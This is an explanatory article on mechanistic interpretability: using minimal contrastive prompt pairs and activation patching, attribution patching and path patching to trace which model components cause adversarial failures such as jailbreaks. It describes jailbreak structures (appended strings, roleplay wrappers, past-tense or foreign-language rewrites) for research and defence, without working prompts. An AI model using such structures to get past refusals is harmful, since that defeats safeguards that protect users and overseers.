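# Contrastive input pairs as a method for locating the components behind adversarial failures in language models

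## What is a contrastive pair, and what does it mean to locate a failure inside a model?

A contrastive pair is two inputs to a language model that differ as little as possible, where one makes the model fail and the other does not. Researchers run the model on both, compare its internal states, and copy states from one run into the other. If copying the state of a single part causes or undoes the failure, that part is a possible cause. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by how its internal parts work.

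Acronym completion provides a harmless example of a contrastive pair. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters, can complete three-letter acronyms, such as by adding "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used an algorithm to change only the third word of such prompts until the model got the third letter wrong. A prompt the model completes correctly and a version it gets wrong, differing only in the third word, form a contrastive pair. The failures clustered on third words beginning with A or S.

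The procedure used for the harmless acronym error also applies to more serious failures, such as a chat model that refuses a dangerous request when it is worded plainly but answers it when it is part of a story.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2, like nearly every large language model since, is a transformer. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common strings tend to be single tokens, while rarer ones tend to be split into several. In an earlier study of the same task, *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) chose words that split after the capital letter, such as "Cane", which becomes "C" and "ane".

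The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, and passes it through a stack of layers, of which GPT-2 Small has 12. No layer replaces the vector. Each one adds something to it, and the running sum at a token's position is the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

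where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds.

Information moves from one token's position to another only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 Small, 144 in total). At each position, a head assigns weights to the current token and those before it, then adds a weighted mix of information from their positions to the residual stream. Separate learned matrices determine which tokens a head draws on and what it copies from them. Heads never draw on later tokens, so changing a word cannot alter any state at earlier positions.

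The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) in each layer is a small two-layer network that processes one position at a time. The individual values between its two layers are called neurons.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by a matrix to get one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Researchers therefore often score a run by its logit difference, the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. On the 800 acronyms of the earlier study, the right letter's logit was on average 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong letter. A difference of that size makes the right letter about nine times as probable.

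A component is any part of the model that a researcher can change separately: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a direction in the residual stream at one token. A direction is a particular combination of the numbers in the residual stream vector. Researchers can measure how far the vector extends along a direction, then increase or decrease that amount.

The software around a chat model wraps every message in a fixed template, with marker tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The markers are the same for every request, but the model's internal states at those tokens vary because attention carries information forward from the whole request. This matters for attacks because the model computes the first token of its reply from the state at the last marker. Any information that influences whether the reply starts with an apology or an answer must therefore reach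 that position by the final layer.

### Adversarial failure, refusal and jailbreak

The formal definition of an adversarial input uses a measure of distance. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* starts with an input $x$ that a network $f$ handles correctly, so that $f(x) = y$. An adversarial sample is another input $x'$ that is imperceptibly close to $x$ on some measure of similarity, so that $\rho(x, x') < \epsilon$, but for which $f(x') \neq y$. Researchers commonly apply this definition to images and sound, where a change can be too small for a person to notice. It fits text less well because tokens are discrete and anyone can see that a word has changed, so closeness has to mean something like "few tokens differ".

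An adversarial failure is a wrong or unsafe output caused by an input that a person or an algorithm changed to produce that output. The term does not cover ordinary mistakes, even serious ones.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, so identifying one requires knowing that the model refuses the same request without the trick. Every jailbreak therefore comes with a rough contrastive pair, made up of the plain request and the altered one. The pair is rougher when the trick changes more of the prompt. Some jailbreaks alter only a few tokens, while others surround the request with several paragraphs of text.

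Papers usually call the two runs "clean" and "corrupted", but which run gets which name varies between papers. "Passing run" and "failing run" are less ambiguous. The passing run ends in the right letter for an acronym pair and in a refusal for a jailbreak pair, even though the requests in the two jailbreak runs are equally harmful.

### Why the two inputs are nearly identical

Much of the processing a model does on any prompt is unrelated to the failure. The model's states reflect the text's language, topic, grammar and length, and the kind of word that should come next. A jailbreak and an unrelated request that the model refused will therefore produce differences almost everywhere, with no reliable way to tell which ones relate to the failure. Comparing two nearly identical prompts cancels out the effects of what they share, and the remaining differences are candidates for the cause.

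In *Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda compares two prompts. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which calls for "Mary". The second changes the second "John" to "Mary" and calls for "John". Neither is a failure, but the same kind of comparison applies to failures. The model's internal states are identical in both runs until the changed name, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. All differences from that point on result from the changed name. Similarly, anything that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally cancels out when the output is measured as the difference between them.

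Some unwanted effects still remain. In this example, a fixed bias in the model favours "John" by about one logit, compared with a total difference of about three. Only averaging over the pair and its mirror image removes this bias.

The cancellation also hides processing that the two prompts have in common. Nanda points out that the John and Mary pair cannot show how the model recognises that a name is due, because both prompts require one. Similarly, if both prompts in an attack pair contain the same dangerous request, comparing them will not show how the model recognises danger, unless the attack works by disrupting that recognition.

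### Where the method comes from

Before the technique was used on attacks, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed it from the statistics of medical trials. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them has its own effect on the disease. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In a language model, an edit to the text corresponds to the drug and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

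Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The total effect of the edit is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, the part that runs through one component, they left "nurse" in the text but set that component to the value it takes when the word is "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word but kept the component at its original value. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, setting just 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads to their values from the edited text had as large an effect as setting all of them.

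Meng and colleagues used a procedure they called causal tracing to find where a model stores facts. They first recorded all internal states on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which calls for "Seattle". They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one recorded state, at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half.

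Causal tracing uses noise in place of a second prompt. The noise can push the model into states that no ordinary text would produce, which may give misleading results. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo copy in activations from other real prompts instead for this reason. Activation patching is now the general name for replacing an activation in one run with its counterpart from another run and measuring the effect on the output.

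### Three claims about a component

"We located the failure in head so-and-so" can mean at least three things, and papers slide between them.

The weakest claim is that the component's activation differs between the passing and the failing run. This can be shown by recording both runs, and it is nearly always true, since almost every state downstream of the changed token will shift a little. Stronger evidence comes from using many prompts to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activation whether the model will refuse. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the activation contains this information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who use refusal as their running example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, accept such a result as evidence that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may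 encode another concept that drives both the activation and the refusal. Vig and colleagues raised the same objection to probes in 2020, that a representation can hold information by coincidence without the model ever using it.

A stronger claim is that changing the component changes the output. Showing this requires an intervention, usually activation patching, and a control. Researchers more often skimp on the control, which is needed because almost any foreign activation will disturb a model somewhat, whatever information it holds.

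Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows how badly this can mislead. The study is about self-explanation, not attacks, though its set-up is close to one. A sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option raised the rate at which three models gave that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked whether the models' later explanations of their answers drew on that sentence internally. In the most promising case he found a direction that encoded the named option very accurately ($R^2$ of 0.95), and intervening on it had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction of matching geometry. Most people would have stopped there. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels, which therefore held no information about the option, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. His remedy is to report only the excess,

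$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

where $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the intervention under test and $\Delta(I_0)$ that of a matched one stripped of the relevant information. For a jailbreak pair, a rough equivalent would be to patch in the same component's activation from an unrelated prompt and subtract whatever that does. A result that fails such a control does not clear the component either. On Eftekharizadeh's rule it counts as "not established", since the influence may run through a route that nobody tested.

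Even a well-controlled intervention does not establish the third claim, that the component explains why the attack works. For example, the model computes its next token only from the residual stream after the last layer at the last token, so patching that state from the failing run into the passing run always reproduces the failing run's next token. Because this happens with every attack, it doesn't explain why any particular attack works.

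An explanation has to specify what in the attack's wording the component responds to, what it then writes into the residual stream, and how later components turn that into a wrong answer. It should also predict which variations of the attack will stop working, and those predictions need testing on prompts that weren't used to find the component. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) partly meets this demanding standard for one grammatical pattern, sentences like the John and Mary example, in a small model, GPT-2 Small. Its account of how the model picks the right name involves 26 attention heads in 7 classes, and still has gaps by the paper's own criteria.

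Given a single jailbreak prompt, one can ask which change to the model's activations would have produced a refusal. Joshi and colleagues accept an answer only as a claim about that one pass through the model. They also consider such counterfactuals largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems to conflict with Vig and colleagues, who see the ability to rerun the same case under any intervention as the great advantage of neural networks over patients. Both are probably right, but about different things. Anyone can overwrite a set of activations and observe the result. But "the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful" is a claim about a concept, and rerunning the model does not establish which set of activations amounts to recognising harm.

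## How is a pair traced through the model, step by step?

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, break activation patching down into six steps. For a jailbreak pair, with attention heads as the components, the steps are:

1. Choose the pair, such as a plain request that the model refuses and an altered version that it answers.
2. Choose the kind of activation to replace, here the output of an attention head.
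3. Run the model on the passing prompt and save the output of every head.
4. Run the model on the failing prompt. At one chosen head, overwrite the output with the saved one, then let the model finish the computation.
5. Measure how far the model's output has moved from that of the ordinary failing run.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every head and, if position matters, for every token.

Overwriting the value in step 4 changes nothing earlier in the model, but later components that use the new value compute new results from it. The measured change therefore includes both what the head adds directly to the logits and its influence through other components. Each replacement takes one run, so testing all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small takes 144 runs, and testing every head at every token of a 20-token prompt takes 2,880.

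The researcher also has to match activations in one run to those in the other. This is easy when the pair swaps one single-token word for another, and harder when a jailbreak surrounds the request with three paragraphs of fiction. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for analysing reward models, which score replies and are often used to train chat models. When inputs differ in length, it copies activations only at the positions both inputs have, counted from the start. For many jailbreak pairs, counting from the end would make more sense, because both prompts have the same template markers there.

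Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large components, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and one token, and moving to smaller ones later. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda does this for the pair about John, Mary and the bag. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the state that matters is the one at the changed name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token, where the model produces its answer, without stopping at any token in between. The path had to start at the changed name and end at the last token, so the experiment's contribution is to show at which layers the effect moves and that it moves directly.

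Even that part shows only where information sits. At layers 7 and 8, the model might be moving the information that "John" is a repeated name, or it might be moving only the name and checking for repetition later. Nanda points out that the sweep would look the same either way.

A sweep can generate hypotheses, but testing them takes a different experiment. If a researcher suspects that five heads account for a refusal, she can leave those five unchanged, overwrite all the other components with their values from failing runs, and check whether the model still refuses. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using a wider range of prompts for this test than for the initial sweep.

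### The normalised effect

Step 5 needs a number. For a refusal, one option is the logit of a token that begins a refusal minus the logit of a token that begins an answer ("Sorry" minus "Sure", say), though the choice of metric can itself alter which components stand out. Raw changes in this score are hard to compare across pairs, since an attack may shift it by six logits on one request and by one on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, therefore follow Wang, Variengien and colleagues in dividing the change by the full gap between the two unmodified runs:

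$$\text{denoising effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{failing}}{\text{passing} - \text{failing}}$$

Take some invented numbers. The refusal-minus-compliance score is +4 in the passing run and −2 in the failing run. The researcher copies one head's output from the passing run into the failing run, and the score rises to +1. The effect is

$$\frac{1 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5$$

so this one head restores half of what the attack took away. An effect of 0 would mean that the patch changed nothing, and 1 that it fully restored the passing run's score. Values outside that range can occur too. If the patch had lowered the score to −3.2, the effect would be −0.2, meaning that the head's passing-run output makes refusal less likely in this context.

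The effects of different heads need not add up to 1. If one head works by influencing another, patching either of them may restore the same part of the gap, and adding their effects would count that part twice. The ratio is also unreliable when the gap is small. If the two runs differ by only 0.1 logits, a trivial disturbance of 0.05 logits appears as an effect of 0.5.

Noising reverses the copying. The researcher now starts from the passing run, inserts the head's output from the failing run, and measures how much of the refusal is lost:

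$$\text{noising effect} = \frac{\text{passing} - \text{patched}}{\text{passing} - \text{failing}}$$

If the score falls from +4 to +3, the effect is 1/6, or about 0.17. Both results can hold for the same head, for instance because other heads perform the same function and maintain the refusal without it.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. *reward-lens* labels its two patching modes the same way. "The behaviour" here means the passing run's behaviour, so the labels are reversed for the failure. If restoring a head brings the refusal back, then the attack's change to that head was necessary for the jailbreak. If inserting the head's failing-run output ends the refusal, then that change would have been sufficient for the jailbreak, even with everything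 else intact. A paper that calls a head "necessary" should therefore specify whether the head is necessary for the refusal or for the jailbreak.

A successful denoising patch also does not show that the component computed the answer itself. Its saved activation comes from a run in which every earlier component processed the passing prompt, so it may only be relaying what they computed. Patching a late component can restore the refusal even if the attack disrupted the computation much earlier in the model.

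### Direct logit attribution

Plain patching measures a component's total effect along all paths. Direct logit attribution measures only what the component adds directly to the logits, and it requires no second prompt or intervention.

Because the residual stream is a sum, each token's logit splits into one term per component. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo write the term for a head with output $h$ and a token $k$ as

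$$\text{logit attribution}_k(h) = W_U[k] \cdot h$$

where $W_U[k]$ is the vector for token $k$ in the matrix that turns the final state into logits. Subtracting the "Sure" term from the "Sorry" term gives the head's contribution to the refusal score. One complication is layer normalisation, a step that rescales the state to a standard size before the model computes the logits. It makes the split inexact unless the researcher treats the scaling factor as a constant, which is the usual practice.

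In the invented failing run, the score of −2 might be the sum of −1.2 from one head, −1.5 from a late MLP and +0.7 from everything else. Repeating the calculation for every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens the head makes more likely, which a single patching score cannot show.

Direct logit attribution can assign a score of almost zero to a component that matters a great deal. For example, a head in layer 3 might affect the output only by changing what a head in layer 10 attends to, in which case the method attributes the whole effect to the layer 10 head.

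### Path patching

Path patching changes the input of only one later component, whereas ordinary patching of a head changes the input of every later component that draws on it. To test the connection from head A to head B, the researcher takes the residual stream that B is about to read in the failing run, subtracts A's output in that run, and adds A's output in the passing run. Only B receives the edited input, and the effect of its new output on the score measures the connection from A to B. Nanda calls this direct path patching, because Wang, Variengien and colleagues use "path patching" for a more complicated version.

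Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case in which plain patching cannot distinguish two arrangements of components A and B. In the first, A influences the output only through B. In the second, A writes to the output directly, while B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A as a whole, and then B as a whole, gives the same results for both arrangements. Patching only the direct path from A to the output distinguishes them, because that path has no effect in the first arrangement and a clear effect in the second. If an attack works through A, this test shows whether changing B could block the attack entirely.

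The path can also end at a single input of a head. An attention head computes a query at the current token and a key at each token it could attend to, and the match between query and key sets the attention weight. A third vector, the value, determines what information the head copies. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda applied a fast estimate of path patching to the John and Mary task and found that head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, both counted from zero) acts on the queries of the later heads that copy names to the output, changing which name they attend to. Patching head 8.6 alone would have shown that it matters, but not how it affects the output.

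Path patching also finds components that an ordinary sweep misses. Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for the John and Mary circuit on 500 prompts by patching one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they swapped a name and used the logit difference as the score, they detected only one of the three main heads that copy the name to the output. Everything they detected belonged to the known circuit, but they concluded that finding all of it takes path patching and considerable manual inspection.

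The drawback of path patching is the number of paths to test. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and three times as many paths if queries, keys and values count separately. Researchers therefore tend to use path patching only after a coarser method has produced a shortlist.

### Attention knockout

Information moves between token positions only through attention, so a researcher can test whether a behaviour depends on a certain route by blocking it. Attention knockout blocks a route by setting the attention weight from a chosen later token to an earlier one to zero, usually in several layers at once. Researchers normally do this by setting the score behind that weight to minus infinity before the model converts scores into weights. The remaining weights then grow so that they still add up to one.

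Some jailbreaks append a string to a harmful request. The researcher can block the template markers at the end of the prompt from attending to the string and check whether the model refuses again. If it does, the failure depends on information moving from the string to those markers. Patching the state at the last marker would show that this state matters, but not which part of the prompt produced it.

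A knockout that has no effect needs careful interpretation. If the researcher blocks only the last marker, information can still travel from the string to an earlier marker and then to the last one. Blocking also forces weights to a value they might never take on ordinary text. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo raise the same objection to replacing activations with zeros.

A more limited form of patching, which Nanda calls attention pattern patching, replaces one attention weight with its value from the other run of the pair. The head then attends partly as it did on the other prompt but copies information from the current one. If this reproduces the failure, the attack works by changing where the head attends. If only patching the whole head reproduces it, the information the head copies must matter as well.

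### Attribution patching

All the patching experiments so far require at least one run of the model per component. This is practical for GPT-2 Small but impractical for studying large models in fine detail. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Testing each combination would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair.

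Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. Let $M(a)$ be the score of the failing run as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the prompt held fixed. The activation is $a_f$ in the failing run and $a_p$ in the passing run. Denoising measures the true effect,

$$\Delta = M(a_p) - M(a_f)$$

A Taylor expansion around the failing run gives

$$M(a_p) = M(a_f) + (a_p - a_f) \cdot \nabla M(a_f) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

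where $\nabla M(a_f)$ is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each number in the activation changes. Dropping the higher-order terms leaves the estimate

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_p - a_f) \cdot \nabla M(a_f)$$

The estimate multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient, which measures how steeply the score responds to small changes in that activation. For noising, the researcher takes the gradient in the passing run instead and reverses the sign of the change.

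The speedup comes from backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a neural network is trained. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every activation. The researcher runs a forward pass on each prompt to record the activations, plus one backward pass, and can then estimate every patch by multiplication. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, however many components there are. Nanda calculates that GPT-2 XL, with 1,200 heads and a prompt of 100 tokens, would need 120,000 patches, so the estimate is about 30,000 times faster than running each one. He admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and look more closely only where patching had an effect.

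The same trick provides a substitute for knockout that takes little compute. Multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient estimates how much the score depends on that weight, using a single prompt. Nanda finds this useful for seeing how information moves, but without a second prompt, the method doesn't cancel out processing unrelated to the difference under study. On the John and Mary task, it may also pick out links that the model uses only to predict that a name comes next.

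### Where the estimate fails

Attribution patching uses a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate when the score depends nonlinearly on an activation. Suppose the score is $\max(0, a - 1)$, which stays at zero until the activation $a$ reaches 1 and then rises steadily. The activation is 0 in the failing run and 3 in the passing run, so actually patching it moves the score from 0 to 2. But the slope at $a = 0$ is zero, so attribution patching estimates the change as $3 \times 0 = 0$, and the component appears irrelevant.

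Starting from the other run gives a different error. At $a = 3$ the slope is 1, so the estimate for moving down to 0 is −3, but the true change is −2. This overestimates the size of the change, but the component still makes it onto the list. Nanda considers overestimates much less harmful than misses, because a researcher can check the top candidates with real patching. Kramár and colleagues recommend this check, which removes false alarms but misses components with an estimate of zero.

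Flat regions like the one in this example are common in transformers. An attention weight very close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes in the query or key, although a large change could move it to the other extreme. Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys that attribution patching had ranked far too low for this reason. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the model, which adds less computation than two forward passes.

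Kramár and colleagues also found that the estimate can miss components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the estimate puts the indirect reduction at 5 instead of 4.5, the total comes out as zero. To address this, the researchers repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time ignoring that layer's contribution, and average the absolute values of the results. They then actually patch random groups of the low-ranked components and calculate how large any missed effects could still be.

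The size of the errors depends heavily on the task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with real patching on fourteen combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between about 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. In GPT-2 Small on the John and Mary task, the estimate for a head known to detect repeated names was 4.4 times too small. The head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate, so anyone who verified only the top 20 candidates would have missed it.

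Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the rest of the network, downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the component's own activation function turned out to be almost uncorrelated with the curvature that matters. They therefore add the next term of the Taylor expansion,

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $\delta = a_p - a_f$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. This moved the misplaced head up to 12th. In one case, the name task in the 410-million-parameter model Pythia, the correction made matters worse and roughly doubled the error, from 22% to 47%. Splitting the move into five smaller steps brought it down to 18%.

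In the toy example, smaller steps can help where an extra term cannot. The curve has no slope or curvature at $a = 0$, so the second-order term is also zero. If the move is split at 1.5, the slope used is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, and the estimate becomes 1.5, much closer to the true 2. The correction takes more computation, with its own passes for each component, so the method loses part of its original speed advantage.

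Attacks also call for caution because many jailbreaks alter dozens of tokens, while Zhang and Wang's method focuses on changes to a single token. Nanda found that the estimate works well for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and badly for the entire residual stream at a position. The estimate is likely to be least accurate for attacks that shift activations a long way. A shortlist from attribution patching can still save a lot of work, but the effect sizes in a paper about jailbreaks should come from real patching.

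### The acronym study

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* was, to its authors' knowledge, the first study to analyse vulnerabilities in this way. Its experiments ran on a laptop graphics card, and the setting is small enough to follow from start to finish.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo began by studying the acronym task, before looking at any failures. They built prompts from nouns that GPT-2 Small treats as single tokens, and gave each prompt a partner by swapping the third word for another from the same list. They then used noising, in which they copied each head's output in turn from the partner run into the original run and recorded the change in the right letter's lead over the best wrong letter. Heads 10.10, 9.9 and 8.11 stood out. Further experiments suggested that all three attend to the third word and copy its initial.

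Their search for failures used gradients to choose new third words from the same list, and they ran it until they had 1,000 failures. They compared how often each initial appeared in this set and in the original data, and calculated the relative increase,

$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{adversarial}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

The increase was roughly 6 for A and 3 for S. The paper describes these as 6 and 3 times more likely, but under this formula an increase of 6 means that A was about seven times as common as before, and an increase of 3 means that S was about four times as common.

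These figures describe what the search found, not how often the model fails. A gradient-based search reaches some words more easily than others, so A may be common partly because words beginning with A are easy to reach. Running the model on every noun in the list and counting the errors by initial would have measured the failure rate for each letter without this bias.

In the last stage, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo used direct logit attribution on the failures with A. They found that all three heads lowered the right letter's lead, and that 10.10 lowered it by far the most. They then split 10.10's output by letter and found that it pushed most strongly towards Q. Failures with S gave the same result.

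This finding is specific, rather surprising, and easy for others to check, but the two halves of the argument rest on different evidence. The study identified the three heads by patching, using ordinary prompts with ordinary word swaps. The claim that 10.10 causes the failures rests on logit attribution alone, since the study never patched the adversarial prompts. Logit attribution shows what 10.10 writes when the model fails, but not whether the model would have answered correctly if 10.10 had written something else.

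The failures could also originate outside the three heads. A component that behaves unusually only on the adversarial words would not stand out in a sweep over ordinary swaps. The study plotted the direct contribution of every head on the failures with A, but its discussion compares only the three, and the plot leaves out the MLPs. Direct attribution also cannot detect a component that acts through head 10.10. If an early MLP corrupted the information about the first letter of certain words, 10.10 would copy the corrupted information accurately, and the error would be attributed entirely to 10.10. Path patching into 10.10's value input could test this.

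The main text also has no comparison for the push towards Q, since both of its logit attribution plots cover only failures. If head 10.10 also pushes towards Q on prompts that the model completes correctly, the push may be a constant bias of the head and have little to do with A and S in particular. A matching plot for successful prompts beginning with the same letters would show whether the push is specific to the failures.

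Patching could test head 10.10 directly, but it would need a different pair from the ones the search produces. Changing the third word usually changes the correct letter too, so copying 10.10's output from the original prompt would favour the original letter instead of A. The two prompts would need third words that both begin with A, one that the model handles correctly and one that it doesn't. If copying 10.10's output from the correct run into the failed run restored the A, there would be much stronger evidence that the head is responsible for the failure.

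*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, considers evidence for a circuit strong when several interventions agree: patching restores the behaviour, removing the components destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search. It also recommends patching in unrelated states as a control. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo have interventional evidence for the acronym task, because the noising experiments show that the three heads matter, but they have none yet for the failures. They also left repair to future work, so the study doesn't show whether correcting 10.10 would fix the words beginning with A and S, or how it would affect the acronyms the model already gets right.

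## What makes a pair informative?

Patching traces only what differs between two prompts, so the choice of pair limits what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", whose correct next word is "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that handle the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian version of the same sentence picks out those that represent the language. In the acronym study, changing the third word usually changed the right answer too, which made those pairs unsuitable for testing head 10.10.

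### Kinds of minimal edit

The smallest edit replaces one token with another and keeps the length and word order the same, but even this can change two things at once. In the John and Mary example, changing the repeated name changes the answer from "Mary" to "John" and also moves it from the second name in the sentence to the first. A component that responds to the edit may therefore represent either the name or its position. In "Mary and John … Mary", the answer is also "John" but stays in second place, so this version differs from the original in the answer's name but not its position.

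The choice of which token to change also matters. In the search that found only one of the three name-copying heads, Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name. That edit also revealed three of the four heads that steer the copying heads' attention. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, patching found all three copying heads but none of the steering heads. Both edits were valid, but either one alone would have missed part of the circuit.

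Changing the word order keeps the vocabulary, and usually the length, but moves several words at once. If position 4 then holds a different word in each prompt, copying the state at that position from one prompt to the other changes both the word and its role in the sentence.

Appending a string to a request doesn't change the model's states on the request itself, so any difference between the runs with and without the string must start in the string or after it. But the plain request has no tokens at the string's positions to compare with. A harmless filler with the same number of tokens can supply them, and so can an optimised suffix that failed to stop the model from refusing.

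Rewriting a request, for instance as a question about the past or in another language, preserves only its meaning, and only approximately. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) distinguishes such rewriting from wrappers, the text that some jailbreaks put around a request. A wrapper leaves the request unchanged, so the request is equally harmful with or without it.

Wrappers can run to several paragraphs, but researchers can split them into segments. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided theirs into a persona, a scenario and a closing block of instructions, and ran all eight combinations of the three. Any two combinations that differ in one segment form a pair that is minimal in meaning, though not in tokens. A segment that has little effect alone could matter a great deal when the others are present, so a pair that adds a persona to a bare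 request may not show what the persona does in the full attack.

### Token alignment

Patching by position replaces the state at one token, say the seventh, with the state at the same position in the other prompt. If one prompt has an extra token near the start, the seventh token is a different word in each prompt. The patch then inserts the state of the wrong word, and the measured effect reflects both the attack and the mismatch in position.

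Unequal token counts limited which pairs Garg and Beck (2026) could patch in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a study of how models recover from damaged inputs. They damaged questions in four ways that left the right answer unchanged: deleting words, replacing words with function words such as "the", shuffling the letters inside words, and inserting irrelevant sentences. Deletion and insertion change the token count, so they patched only the prompts with replaced words or shuffled letters, using five chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Shuffling a word's letters can also split it into more tokens, and they dropped the pairs where this left the lengths unequal.

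Such exclusions can bias the results. Deletion and replacement harmed accuracy the most, but the patching experiments leave out one of them. The misspellings that didn't change the token count may also have disturbed the model least.

In the remaining pairs, patching damaged positions had more effect in early layers, while patching undamaged positions, especially the last one, had more effect in later layers. The pattern was clearest in a 10-layer model without MLPs that Garg and Beck had trained on number sequences. In its first layer, patching a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an undamaged one, but by the fourth or fifth layer, patching an undamaged position had the larger effect. They averaged the absolute size of the changes, so these figures don't indicate whether patching raised or lowered the logit.

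Two prompts can have the same number of tokens and still be misaligned. If the second word of one prompt has one more token than its counterpart and the fourth word has one fewer, everything in between is off by one position. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) therefore requires all five word boundaries in its sentence openings to fall at the same token positions in both members of a pair.

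Few jailbreak pairs would pass that test. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem by patching only the template tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every prompt. This works for an attack of any length, but it cannot show where in the prompt the failure begins. *The Point of No Return* (2026) compares honest and deceptive continuations of a text, and adds sentences to the honest one until it has enough tokens to patch. Even then, the fifth token of an honest sentence may not play the same role as the fifth token of a deceptive one. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) instead matches tokens by a rule that stretches or shrinks the request.

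### Noise, probability and windows of layers

Zhang and Nanda's 2023 study is the usual starting point for choosing a method. They reran several known localisation experiments, changing one methodological choice at a time to check whether patching still found the same components.

Zhang and Nanda first compared random noise with real replacement prompts. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject's tokens produced a clear peak around layer 16, in line with the causal tracing results of Meng and colleagues. Replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, made the peak almost disappear. Noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. But on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacement gave the sharper result, by a factor of up to four, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of result into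 the other.

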